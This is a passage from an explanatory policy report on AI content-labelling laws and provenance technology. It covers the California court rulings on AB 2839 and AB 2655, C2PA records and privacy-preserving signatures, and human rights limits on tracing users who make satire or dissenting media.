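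Parody was exempt only if it was labelled as media that "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the label had to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. The label would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video.

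Suppose the largest caption in a video is a six-letter name that fills half the width of the screen. At that size, about 12 characters fit on a line, so the required sentence, which starts with "This video", needs six lines. On an ordinary widescreen video, those six lines would be taller than the screen. The rule therefore penalised videos with big captions, which are common in mock advertisements, while a video with only small text could carry a small label.

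California argued that ordinary parody did not need the exemption, because it does not pretend to be authentic. But the state had earlier told the court that a voter might have thought the Harris video was real. When the judge asked whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position. A satirist trying to follow the law would have had to decide whether it covered their own video before posting it.

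### What the court held

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked most of California's AB 2839 on 2 October 2024 and ruled against the whole law on 29 August 2025. In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. One example was a set of robocalls that appeared to come from President Biden and told New Hampshire voters not to vote.

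California's AB 2839 failed because the state had not used the least restrictive means of protecting elections, as the US Constitution's First Amendment requires for this kind of restriction. The judge suggested that the state could limit the ban to false claims about when, where and how to vote, or let only the candidates who were harmed sue. Defamation law already covers some of the damage, and fact-checkers can answer a fake without suppressing it. The law also favoured one side of an argument, since it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered them.

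The judge wrote that a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire "would kill the joke". This was a legal judgment about forced speech and an oversized notice, and the court cited no test of whether labelled jokes are less funny. The Harris video's popularity does not settle that question either, because so many people saw it through a post that did not call it a parody.

California offered to drop the rule on letter size, but the judge refused to save the label that way because the remaining rule would have singled out satire while leaving more harmful, humourless deepfakes unlabelled. The 2024 order had left open the possibility that labelling requirements might be constitutional if they were narrow enough. It had also left in force a rule requiring spoken notices at the start and end of some recordings and every two minutes in between. The 2025 ruling struck down that rule too.

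A smaller label that applied to all realistic deepfakes would avoid the two most obvious defects, but it would still have to pass the same strict test. The court applies that test to any law that compels non-commercial speech, even a simple transparency rule. Kohls therefore objects both to the size of the label and to having to carry the government's words at all.

The final order prevents California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and the other two plaintiffs, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert. The order does not directly protect other satirists, though they could cite the judge's reasoning if someone sued them.

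### The platform law and the appeal

AB 2655 required platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a user's report. Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's response could sue it. The law exempted satire, but platforms would have had to decide what qualified, and they would have faced no penalty for removing too much.

Rumble, a video site that challenged the law, relies on staff to check posts and receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) argues that the deadlines would force Rumble to remove or label reported posts in all but the clearest cases. Rumble has an interest in making the burden sound heavy, but the law did penalize sites only for doing too little about posts, not for removing or labelling too many. India's takedown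 rules create a similar incentive.

On 20 August 2025 the court blocked AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents states from holding platforms liable as publishers of their users' posts. In a separate order nine days later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) left the constitutional objections undecided, including whether the label violated free speech. California had agreed not to enforce the law against services such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube while the Section 230 ruling stood.

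California appealed on 19 September 2025, but only over AB 2655. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026 and its opponents answered in March, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running account by Kohls's lawyers. The account listed no decision as of August 2026. If the appeal court overturns the Section 230 ruling, California's promise not to enforce the law will end and the free-speech objections will matter again.

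In September 2026, federal judge Susan Watters found that another election deepfake law violated the First Amendment and ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking it, Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. These decisions do not directly help satirists in China or India, where the First Amendment does not apply.

### Evidence on self-censorship

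In the 2024 order, the court found that AB 2839 would chill Kohls's speech. It did not measure how many videos people had decided not to make, and by then Kohls had posted another video mocking an elected official. A satirist with lawyers and a large audience is also a poor guide to how an anonymous person in a more dangerous country would behave.

Research on real-name rules comes closer to measuring the harm to dissidents and satirists. South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities from 2007, although users could still post under a nickname. This resembles China's hidden label in that readers do not see the name but the authorities may be able to obtain it. Daegon Cho's *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (2011) found that participation fell at first but that the law had no lasting effect on it. Users also became less abusive, especially those who posted most.

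Those results suggest that identification can improve behaviour without permanently silencing a forum, although people may still avoid the riskiest subjects after the number of posts recovers. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, partly because it discouraged people from expressing opinions and had not clearly reduced unlawful posts. The court also noted that users had moved to foreign websites.

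Fu, Chan and Chau (2013) found in *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China* that real-name registration on Weibo in 2012 might have stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects in the short term. The cause is hard to isolate, because the authorities also made Weibo suspend comments for three days that spring after rumours of a coup.

An experiment can separate the effect of fearing surveillance from the effects of other events. For *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 American participants that the government might be monitoring their online activity, then asked them all whether they would comment on a Facebook post about US air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to express views they thought were unpopular, mainly among those who considered the monitoring justified. The study measured only what participants said they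 would do, and they did not face prison for commenting.

These findings apply only partly to AI labels. People who have to hand over an identity document or phone number to register an account know about the risk. A content number is easy to overlook, and someone who has never heard of it will not censor themselves because of it. If the police publicised an arrest made by tracing such a number, many more people would learn about the risk, and some would probably stop making political videos.

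China already requires real-name accounts, which may have silenced many of the people the label would frighten. The label is likely to have the most additional effect on people who make material for others to post. Some of them may switch to foreign tools or to software that runs on their own computers instead of giving up, much as South Korean users moved to foreign sites.

A direct test would compare how much political satire people made with Chinese AI tools before and after September 2025, and include a comparison group that used tools without content numbers. Researchers would also need to ask satirists what they had abandoned, since unpublished work leaves little trace, but those with the most to fear would have good reason not to answer.

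## Technical designs that show origin without naming the author

A label can show that somebody used AI, which tool they used, or who they were. A viewer deciding whether to believe a video of a minister mainly needs to know whether AI made it. The tool's name helps a fact-checker, who can ask the company behind it to confirm the mark. Neither the viewer nor the fact-checker needs the name of the person who made the video, though the police may want it in a fraud case. China's metadata record can be used to find that name through the provider's log. Other designs leave the name out or make it very hard to recover.

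### Recording the process instead of the person

WITNESS proposes a "recipe" that records what AI and people each contributed to a piece of content, and how. Suppose a human rights group uses AI to subtitle footage of a police raid. A plain "AI-generated" label could make viewers doubt the footage, while a recipe would show that AI wrote only the subtitles. Tech Policy Press' *India bets on AI detection. Every regulator should watch what happens next* describes a protest photo from Tehran that somebody had altered with an editing tool. A record of the original source and the changes would have let people verify the genuine picture underneath. Without one, they had to rely on detection software alone.

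WITNESS also wants companies to leave personal information out of the record by default. That may not be enough, because a detailed recipe can identify someone even without a name. An unusual combination of software, places and working hours may fit only one person, especially across several months of pictures, so a safe recipe also has to omit some details of the process. WITNESS examined this danger of identification in a report on surveillance risks, launched in July 2026 and described in *Trustworthy by Design*.

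### How a C2PA record works

WITNESS considers C2PA the existing standard that comes closest to meeting its requirements. The name also belongs to the body that publishes the standard, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, in which Adobe, Google, Microsoft and other large companies take part. A camera that follows the specification from C2PA (2026) builds a record in five steps:

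1. It writes assertions, which are separate statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the GPS location.
2. It adds a hash of the picture, a short code that would change if anybody altered the picture.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key.
5. It includes a certificate, in which an outside issuer vouches for the key.

Together these form a manifest, which the camera stores in the file. Verification software checks the signature and the hashes, and whether the certificate's issuer is on C2PA's trust list of approved issuers. If somebody edits the picture in a compatible program, the program adds another manifest that refers to the earlier one.

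Under the C2PA standard, the signer is usually a device or program, so the record need not name anyone. Since version 2.0, the assertions that C2PA controls cannot explicitly include personal information, according to a harms assessment by C2PA (2024). People who want credit for their work can add a separate *Identity Assertion*, which contains their own signature over the statements they choose to endorse.

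An optional name can still end up in a file by accident. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a fictional case from WITNESS's report. A film-maker installs editing software and enters her name and email address. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced menu where she could turn this off. When she anonymously sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, her name is in the file.

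### Identification without a name

A certificate can identify someone even if it contains only a string of numbers. Paquin (2026) points out in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that the issuer can recognise a certificate it gave to a particular device. Reusing a certificate also links pictures. If a photographer uses the same certificate for a picture published under her own name and another published anonymously, anyone can compare the certificates and see that they match.

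Google's Pixel 10 phones use a new key and certificate for every photo, so viewers can't link pictures by their certificates. The phone's security hardware proves to Google that each certificate request comes from a genuine device and app, so the user doesn't have to log in. Google also has a policy of not logging IP addresses or similar information. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, conclude that not even Google can use the certificates to link a user's pictures, but Paquin classifies one-use certificates as traceable by their issuer. Privacy from Google depends partly on Google following its own policy.

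Exact times also narrow the search. In the earlier example of a service that makes 100,000 pictures a day, a time accurate to the second left only one or two candidates. Rounding the time to the hour would leave about 4,200, and a viewer would still know roughly when the picture was made.

The name of the tool can reveal the author if few people use it. In another of WITNESS's fictional cases, a human rights organisation removes its name from footage of war crimes but leaves in the signature of its editing tool. The same signature appears in videos that the organisation has published openly. Few other people in the region use that tool, so investigators can work out who supplied the footage.

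C2PA lets people redact assertions. The software deletes the assertion but leaves its hash in the signed claim, so viewers can see that something is missing. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) gives the example of a photojournalist in a war zone who includes a location for the editor and asks the publisher to remove it before publication. But a watermark in the picture may lead back to the unredacted version if an online database holds an earlier record. C2PA's harms assessment warns of this and recommends that creators be able to choose whether to use such databases, and to delete their records from them.

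Other privacy measures have weakened the security of the C2PA standard. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that the Pixel 10 Pro left GPS data outside the part of the file that the signature protects. C2PA allows this so that people can remove a location later. The researchers inserted a false location, and an approved checking tool displayed it without a warning. The phone and a later version of the standard now include some of the changes they suggested.

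For privacy reasons, C2PA also made it optional to check whether an issuer has cancelled a certificate. Software that does check must ask an online service about that particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a complete list of cancelled certificates would be more private, but C2PA forbids this. In one case, somebody used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon cancelled the certificate, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence.

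### The trust list and unsigned pictures

Somebody has to decide which issuers to trust, because otherwise a forger could set up an issuer and certify fakes. C2PA manages the main list of trusted issuers. It acknowledges in its harms assessment that small and open-source tools may have difficulty getting onto the list, and that costs may exclude marginalised people. Large companies take part in the body that sets the conditions, so they can influence which competitors' records count as trustworthy. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA also certifies products based largely on what their makers report, without examining the source code.

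A related dispute is over how to treat pictures that have no record of their origin. Lynch and Hanna want to replace the division between "AI" and "not AI" with one between media that has verifiable proof of how it was made and media that doesn't. They are rightly concerned that when only AI content carries labels, people tend to assume everything else is real. However, their approach puts genuine footage from an old phone in the same category as an unmarked fake.

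Paquin expects that platforms could eventually favour signed media, much as the web came to favour encrypted sites. That would help a state broadcaster with new cameras more than a protester whose phone can't sign anything. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) proposes a more private system for cameras and acknowledges the same imbalance in legal settings between manufacturers that participate and those that don't.

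A missing record is best treated as no evidence either way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes C2PA records as "silent when absent", since screenshots and most uploads remove them. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) likewise treats the origin of a file without a record as unresolved. Viewers and courts may not be as careful.

### California's division between system and personal data

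California law distinguishes between AI tools and the people who use them. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), amended in October 2025, has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text, and offer users an optional visible label. Unlike China's rules, the Act does not require ordinary users to label anything.

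The Act divides provenance data into two kinds. "System provenance data" describes the type of device or service that produced a file, or the file's authenticity, and cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user. "Personal provenance data" contains personal information, or unique details of a device or service that can reasonably be associated with a user.

Providers must offer a free tool that detects content from their own systems. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that this tool is narrower than a general AI detector. The tool must show any system data it finds and must not show personal data. The provider may not keep personal provenance data from files that people submit, or keep the files longer than necessary. It also may not collect personal information from the tool's users, except contact details from those who send feedback and agree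 to be contacted. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

These are strong limits on the detector, but the Act doesn't forbid a company from putting personal data in the file, where other software might read it. Where feasible and reasonable, the hidden disclosure must also include the time and a "unique identifier". The Act doesn't specify what this must identify, so a provider could use a separate number for every picture. It neither requires nor forbids a log linking those numbers to accounts. A California provider could therefore trace files to users in much the same way as a Chinese one.

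The 2025 amendment created another gap by excluding information inside a digital signature from the definition of personal provenance data. The exclusion has a practical reason, since nobody can check who vouches for a file if the signer is hidden. But the Act's definition of a signature includes signatures that identify a user, so if a program signs a photographer's work in her name, the ban on showing personal data does not protect her.

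From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users the available system data. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip this data or digital signatures that follow widely adopted standards. This should preserve much more evidence of where files came from, but could also preserve a photographer's name. From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly supply systems that don't add the required marks.

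From 1 January 2028, camera and phone makers must also ensure that their new devices add a hidden record by default and let users choose whether to include it. The record must include the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time, but it need not include a serial number or the owner's name.

### Watermarks that show only that AI was used

A watermark can contain no number at all. The provider marks every user's output with the same secret key, and the detector reports only whether the mark is present. Anthropic's text watermark also contains nothing that identifies a user. According to CMOtech UK, it has a negligible effect on speed and doesn't make the model more expensive to run.

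Using the same watermark key for every user hides the user from anyone who has the file, even if they also have the key. If each user had a separate key, the provider could identify the user by trying every key until one matched. Separate keys would also make false matches more common. With ten million users and a one-in-a-million chance of a false match for each key, an unmarked file would match about ten users on average.

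If a shared key leaks, a forger can put the provider's mark on anything, and the provider has to replace the key for everyone. Cameras that share a signing key have a similar problem, because cancelling the certificate after one theft would affect all of them.

The other drawback of a watermark without a number is that it can't be used to find a fuller record after the metadata is lost. A number needn't expose anyone if it leads only to a record of the tool and the edits, and nobody has logged the number against an account.

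A forger could copy the number from one person's watermark onto another picture. One safeguard is to compare that picture with a fingerprint, a numerical summary of the original's appearance. Awan and Collomosse tested this on 2,000 pictures carrying the wrong number. A system designed to recognise copies rejected all of them, but a general image-recognition model rejected only 418.

### Credentials that hide the signer

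Sometimes a viewer needs to know something about the maker without knowing who they are. A news agency may want to prove that one of its photographers took a picture of a massacre. It may also prefer not to know which photographer took it, so that no government can force it to reveal the name.

An agency can give a photographer an anonymous credential, which is a signed statement that the photographer is a member. The photographer's device uses the credential to calculate a fresh proof of membership for each picture. Viewers can confirm that the agency issued a valid credential, but neither they nor the agency can tell from the proof whose it was, or whether two pictures came from the same person. The leading method is BBS, and the IETF, an internet standards body, is working on a standard for it.

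The main drawback is incompatibility with C2PA, whose claim signatures accept only ordinary certificates. The agency also can't tell which photographer signed a fake, so it is harder to deal with one dishonest member. Paquin has built a prototype, but it uses a demonstration credential rather than one from a real news agency.

Paquin's other prototype starts with an ordinary signed picture and replaces the signature with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In this case, the proof shows that a trusted issuer certified the signer but hides the certificate's serial number and key. This doesn't require new certificates, though existing checking software can't yet read the result.

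A group signature is useful when somebody may later need to identify the signer. Any member can sign for the group, and viewers learn only that a member did so. Unlike a simple anonymous credential, a group signature scheme gives an "opener" a key that reveals which member signed. Anyone who can put pressure on the opener can therefore identify the signer too. C2PA would also have to change its specification to accept these signatures.

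### Proofs about hidden originals

Cropping a bystander out of a photo changes the content, so the camera's original signature no longer matches it. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a signed original exists and that cropping it produces exactly the published picture, without revealing the part that was removed. Awan and Collomosse trace this idea to PhotoProof, a 2016 system that could handle only small images. Later systems, including VerITAS in 2025, support a limited set of edits, such as cropping, rotation and changes in brightness.

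These proofs hide the original from viewers, but whoever makes the proof must have the original. They don't hide the photographer unless the design also hides the certificate. They show only that someone made a permitted edit, and a permitted crop can still mislead, for example by removing an attacker from a picture of a fight.

Awan and Collomosse apply the same kind of proof to the record itself, in what they call soft redaction. The photojournalist in the war zone could delete the exact location and prove instead that the picture was taken within 300 km of a particular city. Calculating distances on a globe involves trigonometry, which is expensive inside such a proof. The software therefore proves that

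*a* ≤ sin²(*R* / 2*E*)

where *R* is the permitted distance, *E* is the Earth's radius, and *a* is a quantity that software calculates from the two sets of coordinates and that increases with distance. It replaces the sines and cosines with simpler formulas. Across distances of up to 1,500 km, 99% of the resulting errors were below about 1.1 km.

On a laptop, a location proof took 0.64 seconds to make and 0.22 seconds to check, and it added only 768 bytes to the file. Proofs about more complicated data take longer to make, and one comparing two detailed facial descriptions took nearly seven seconds. The location system is a prototype, and C2PA doesn't yet have a standard place to store the system's proofs.

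If a service answered any question about distance, repeated questions could reveal the photographer's location. A circle with a radius of 1,500 km covers about 7 million square kilometres, but if each answer halved the remaining area, 23 answers would narrow it to less than one square kilometre. To prevent this, the service would have to publish one fixed proof or strictly limit the questions.

### Checking a file without leaving a record

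The person who checks a file may need protection, as well as the person who made it. A journalist who receives a leaked video could reveal the leak by uploading the video to a company's detector. Even if the company deletes the video, a log of the journalist's IP address and the time of the upload could show investigators who had it. According to WITNESS's report, some C2PA checks also contact an outside server without the viewer's knowledge.

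The most private solution is to run the check on the journalist's own device. This is straightforward for signatures, because checking one doesn't require a secret. It is riskier for watermarks, because a company that releases its decoder also lets forgers test whether they have removed the mark.

If the decoder stays on the company's server, the company can delete the files and keep no logs. This protects the journalist from investigators who arrive later, but not from a company that secretly keeps records. California's ban on collecting personal information already applies to detectors in general use, and the EU's Code of Practice requires deletion after a check. Neither gives the journalist a technical way to confirm that the company complied.

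### One picture under four designs

Suppose Lin, from the earlier Chengdu example, could make the same picture of a local official with four services, each designed differently. The mark survives intact in every case. Each provider knows who its customers are but keeps no prompts or pictures, and it rounds any time it records to the day.

| Design | What the file shows | What the provider's records show | What both show together |
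|---|---|---|---|
| Content number and generation log | Which provider's AI made the picture, and its number | Which account made each numbered item | Lin's account |
| Watermark showing only AI use | With the decoder, that this provider's AI made the picture | Who the customers are | That the maker was probably one of the customers |
| One-use certificate | Which tool made the picture, with no link to Lin's other work | Which account received each certificate, if the provider kept a list | Lin's account if the list exists, otherwise only that a customer made it |
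| Anonymous credential | That an approved customer used the tool | Who received a credential | That the maker used one of those credentials |

The content number and the one-use certificate can both be traced to Lin if the provider keeps a list of which customer received each one, even though they look very different to a viewer. With the watermark or the anonymous credential, seizing the customer records does not reveal which customer made the picture. The protection is still weak if the provider has only a few customers in Chengdu.

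All four designs fail if the provider stores each picture with the account that requested it, because the police could then search for the picture and ignore the mark. An online service has to receive the request, so hiding Lin from the provider would also require anonymous access or software that runs on Lin's own computer.

### Fraud, joint opening and coercion

Marks that can't be traced put victims of crime at a disadvantage. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to steal a pensioner's savings, the police can't use an AI-only watermark to find the customer who made the recording, though they may still have the phone number and the bank transfer. This matters more when the file is the only lead, as with a sexual deepfake posted anonymously on a foreign website. A traceable mark could help there, though a careful criminal can strip it or use a tool that doesn't add one.

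Group signatures offer a compromise, because the opener's key can be split among several bodies. For example, five bodies could each hold a share, and identifying a signer would require any three of them. They might include a court, a privacy regulator and a press freedom group, and they could agree to act only after a judge approves the request. *Semantic Non-Assembly* describes a related system. In the versions that allow records to be traced, identifying a camera requires records from two separate parts of the system.

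The benefit depends on how independent the bodies are. If each of the five had a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure, and their decisions were unrelated, the chance that at least three would give in would be about 0.9%. If one government could coerce all five together, the chance would be 10%, the same as with a single body. Placing the shares in different countries would help but would also slow urgent fraud investigations.

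WITNESS argues that disclosing a user's identity should require a judge's authorisation, but warns that even court-ordered disclosure is dangerous in countries where the authorities have targeted journalists and activists. It therefore wants personal information left out of provenance data by default.

A future government could also use an opening key to identify people who signed pictures under a previous one. Destroying old keys after a fixed period would reduce this risk, but victims who came forward later would lose the chance to learn who made the pictures.

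None of these designs can protect people from a government that forbids their use. According to WITNESS's report, a state could require journalists to register their identities with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials, without any change to C2PA's specifications.

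## Legal limits that separate labelling from censorship

Technical designs can hide a user's identity from the state only where the law allows companies to use them. A labelling law can also limit abuse by setting rules on who must label, what happens to an unlabelled post and who may learn a user's name. International human rights law provides a test of whether such a law goes too far.

### The Article 19 test

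Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty in force since 1976, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions:

- It is provided by law.
- It serves a listed aim, namely the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
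- It is necessary and proportionate to that aim.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), the main official guide to Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, strictly interprets the article's conditions for restricting expression. A law must be precise enough for people to know how to comply, and it may not give officials unlimited discretion. The state must choose the least intrusive measure that would work. To restrict a particular expression, it must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. An insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty.

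European law has a very similar test. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a restriction must be "necessary in a democratic society", and the European Court of Human Rights has held that "necessary" means more than useful or reasonable.

China signed the treaty on 5 October 1998 but has not ratified it, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights*. China therefore doesn't have to follow the treaty's specific provisions, as Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China* explains, although a signatory must act in good faith and not defeat the treaty's purpose. Critics can apply the treaty's test to China, but a satirist there can't use it to win a case. India and every EU member state are full parties.

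### Four measures under the test

A visible label on realistic fakes can meet all three conditions. It protects people from fraud and impersonation, which falls under protecting the rights of others, and it leaves the post online. It would fail if the law were vague about what needs a label, or if the label were more intrusive than necessary. California's requirement for an oversized notice on parody failed a similar test under the US Constitution. Some aims of China's wider rules, such as keeping to "the correct political direction", are not among those the treaty lists.

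A hidden identifier is harder to justify because it can restrict anonymity. A 2015 United Nations report by David Kaye, then the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, applies the test in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to such restrictions. Governments negotiating the covenant considered adding the words "anonymity is not permitted" but rejected them, partly because authors might need protection and partly because the words could have prevented the use of pen names.

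A mark that shows only that AI was used hardly affects anonymity, but a separate number for every file weakens it by making tracing easier, and viewers don't need that number. According to the United Nations report, a state must meet a very heavy burden to justify a measure that affects many people who pose no threat. The main Chinese AI services gave users more than a billion labelled files in four months. Even if criminals had used a million of them, 99.9% of the files would have had nothing to do with crime.

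A government could reply that every file needs a number because nobody knows in advance which one a fraudster will use. That makes universal numbering useful, but the test requires it to be necessary, and the police have other leads in most frauds. The government's case is stronger for anonymous sexual deepfakes.

A compulsory generation log affects anonymity even more, because it connects the number to an account. The United Nations report objects to broad data retention laws because they expand surveillance and increase the risk of data theft. A law requiring every provider to record who generated what would probably fail the test, though an order to preserve one suspect's records could pass. China's log of people who request unlabelled copies covers fewer people than a general log would, but it still includes many who are not suspected of anything.

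Removing a post solely because it lacks a label is the hardest of the four to defend. A missing label doesn't show that the post threatens anyone, and adding a label is less intrusive than deleting the post. The state can justify removing a cloned voice recording that gives voters the wrong election date, because removal protects the right to vote. But that justification rests on the false date, so it would apply equally to a labelled recording.

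### Who must label, and what

If the law requires only AI companies to label content, officials can't punish a satirist for forgetting to. The EU comes close to this by exempting private individuals. But someone who strips the mark from a scam video then doesn't break the labelling law, so the police must rely on fraud law. The companies that build the AI tools also need a clear duty to label. Tech Policy Press criticises India's rules for placing the whole obligation on platforms, which then have to detect content that its makers never marked.

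A narrow scope limits selective enforcement. If a law covers all AI output, including cat pictures and chatbot answers, almost everyone will violate it at some point, and officials can choose which violators to pursue. A law limited to realistic images, audio and video gives them fewer pretexts, but it would not cover false text, such as the knife-attack story that Dong published in Sichuan.

Exemptions protect people whom even a narrow labelling duty would harm. The UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which four international free-speech officials adopted in October 2025, calls on states not to suppress satire or political commentary when they respond to the risks of AI. Propagandists can abuse an exemption for satire by calling a deceptive video a joke. The law must also settle who bears the burden of proof, because if satirists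 have to prove that they are joking, an official who dislikes the joke can deny them the exemption.

An exemption for journalism could create a new form of control if the state decides who is a journalist. The UN Human Rights Committee includes bloggers and others who publish their own work in its definition of journalists, and considers general state registration of journalists incompatible with Article 19. The exemption therefore has to depend on what someone is doing, such as reporting on a matter of public interest, rather than on whether they hold a press card. This also makes the exemption easier for impostors to claim.

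People who rely on anonymity for protection must be allowed to remove identifying data. Most labelling laws ban people from removing marks, and WITNESS warns that under India's ban people would have no lawful basis for redacting metadata that identifies them. In its response to the EU's rules, WITNESS wrote that "the right to remain unverified matters as much as the ability to verify". A law could let people delete a name, a location or an account number while requiring them to keep the statement that AI was used. Investigators would lose some leads, but viewers would still know that the content was synthetic.

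### Posts without a label

If platforms must correct a missing label before they can remove a post, the missing label becomes a much weaker pretext for removal. If a satirist can add the label and keep the video online, an official who still wants it removed has to object to its content. The Chinese platforms that fixed about five labels for every video they removed show that correction is practical on a large scale.

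A harmful fake can spread while a platform waits to act. The platform can reduce this risk by adding a provisional notice immediately, though the notice will sometimes be wrong. WITNESS wants platforms to tell users before removing their content and give them time to object, except for child abuse material and intimate images.

*The Santa Clara Principles* already set detailed standards for notice and appeal. Access Now, ARTICLE 19, WITNESS and 11 other organisations wrote them for companies that moderate content. Apple, Google, Meta and nine other major companies have endorsed them since the first version appeared in 2018. The second version, drafted in 2020 and 2021, also covers measures milder than removal, such as showing a post to fewer people.

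Under the Principles, a platform should tell users which rule they broke, how it found the post and whether a state body was involved. It should name that body unless the law forbids this. Appeals should be heard by someone who took no part in the original decision and who knows the language and cultural context. The user should be able to submit new evidence, such as the original recording. Platforms should also consider faster appeals for urgent material, such as political posts during an election.

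These standards would help someone whose genuine protest footage was labelled as AI-generated, and they would make it harder for officials to order a removal secretly. They are expensive, though. In the earlier illustration of automated detection in China, software wrongly flagged 5.85 million genuine videos a day. If 1% of those users appealed and each review took ten minutes, the platforms would need about 1,200 reviewers working eight hours a day. A small platform might ban AI content to avoid the expense.

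The Principles also state that they are not a template for regulation. WITNESS, which helped write them, nevertheless uses them to assess India's rules. Using them this way is reasonable for basic matters such as notice and appeal, but a law that copied every detail could be too demanding for small companies.

### Access to a user's identity

If a court must approve disclosure, an offended official can't get a satirist's name just by sending the provider a letter. The United Nations report recommends requiring a court order, decided case by case, for any specific limit on anonymity. It cites a 2014 ruling by Canada's Supreme Court against the police practice of identifying anonymous internet users without a warrant. It also argues that people need to know when their data has been forcibly disclosed, because otherwise they can't seek a remedy.

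Court approval takes time, which matters when a blackmailer is threatening to publish a sexual deepfake that evening. One solution is to let the police order the provider to preserve the relevant record immediately, but let them see it only after a judge has approved. Notifying the user can also wait if it would let a suspect destroy evidence, as long as the judge sets a date for it.

Short log retention limits what officials can obtain even with a judge's approval. Suppose Lin, from the earlier Chengdu example, makes one political picture a week. A six-month log would link about 26 pictures to Lin's account, while a 30-day log would link about four. If the police first asked for a picture's record 45 days after Lin made it, the 30-day log would no longer contain it.

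Much of the harm from keeping logs only briefly falls on victims of crime. A log kept for 30 days would not help a pensioner who discovers a fraud after two months. China sets only a minimum period for keeping its log of unlabelled copies, but a maximum would better address the danger of censorship.

### Independent oversight and published counts

A regulator independent of the government is less likely to pursue satire of ministers while ignoring fakes that help them. In India, by contrast, the government amended its internet rules in 2023 to set up a fact-checking body that would decide whether posts about the government were false or misleading. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in March 2024, according to Human Rights Watch.

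A labelling regulator's independence depends mainly on how its members are appointed and how it is funded. The Council of Europe recommends open, merit-based appointments and secure funding for expert bodies that monitor generative AI's effects on free expression, and the same conditions would suit a labelling regulator. An independent regulator is expensive and needs staff with scarce technical skills. Voters also have less control over it than over a minister, so it should have to publish the reasons for its decisions, and people should be able to challenge those decisions in court.

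Published counts can help outsiders spot abuse that no single user would notice. *The Santa Clara Principles* recommend that companies report, for each country, how many demands came from state bodies, which bodies made them, whether a court was involved and how many demands the company obeyed. Governments should also publish their own figures, including requests from regional authorities. Human Rights Watch describes the number of blocking requests in India as unknown because the government makes them in secret, so outsiders can't carry out even this basic check there.

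A labelling law would need to require some additional figures. The Principles cover demands to restrict posts and accounts, but not requests for users' identities, and those requests are the main danger of a content number. It would also help to know how many posts were removed solely because they lacked a label, and how many of those concerned politics. Very detailed counts could expose a live investigation in a small country, so regulators might have to delay some figures or combine them.

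### Countries where courts are not independent

Most of these safeguards depend on someone who can say no to the government. Chinese judges work under the Communist Party's leadership, so requiring their approval might be a formality that protects no one. The appeals channels that China's Deep Synthesis Provisions require don't give dissidents an independent body to turn to either.

Courts that are more independent don't completely solve the problem, because a government that loses in court can often find another power that the ruling didn't cover. Human Rights Watch argues that India's government has used later amendments to get around the Supreme Court's 2015 safeguards for blocking orders.

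Supporters of data minimisation have a good reply to this objection. The police can't demand a number or log that the provider never created, however obedient the judge is. Unlike a promise to use data responsibly, this protection doesn't depend on who is in power. WITNESS's *Privacy First Transparency*, a response to the first draft of the EU's code, accordingly asks companies to limit any user data in marks to what is strictly necessary.

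But a government can order companies to start collecting user data. India's 2021 amendments introduced a traceability requirement that, according to Human Rights Watch, would compromise end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people exchanging messages read them. The draft amendment of March 2026 would further expand official powers over users' personal data, according to Amnesty International's *India* (2026). In China, companies already hold users' identities because of real-name verification.

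Even so, a later order is less dangerous than an existing archive. Suppose Lin had spent two years using a tool that added no numbers and kept no pictures or prompts, and the government then ordered the provider to start numbering and logging. The police couldn't use the new system to trace the 100 or so pictures Lin had already made. If the provider had kept a log from the start, they could look up all of them on the first day.

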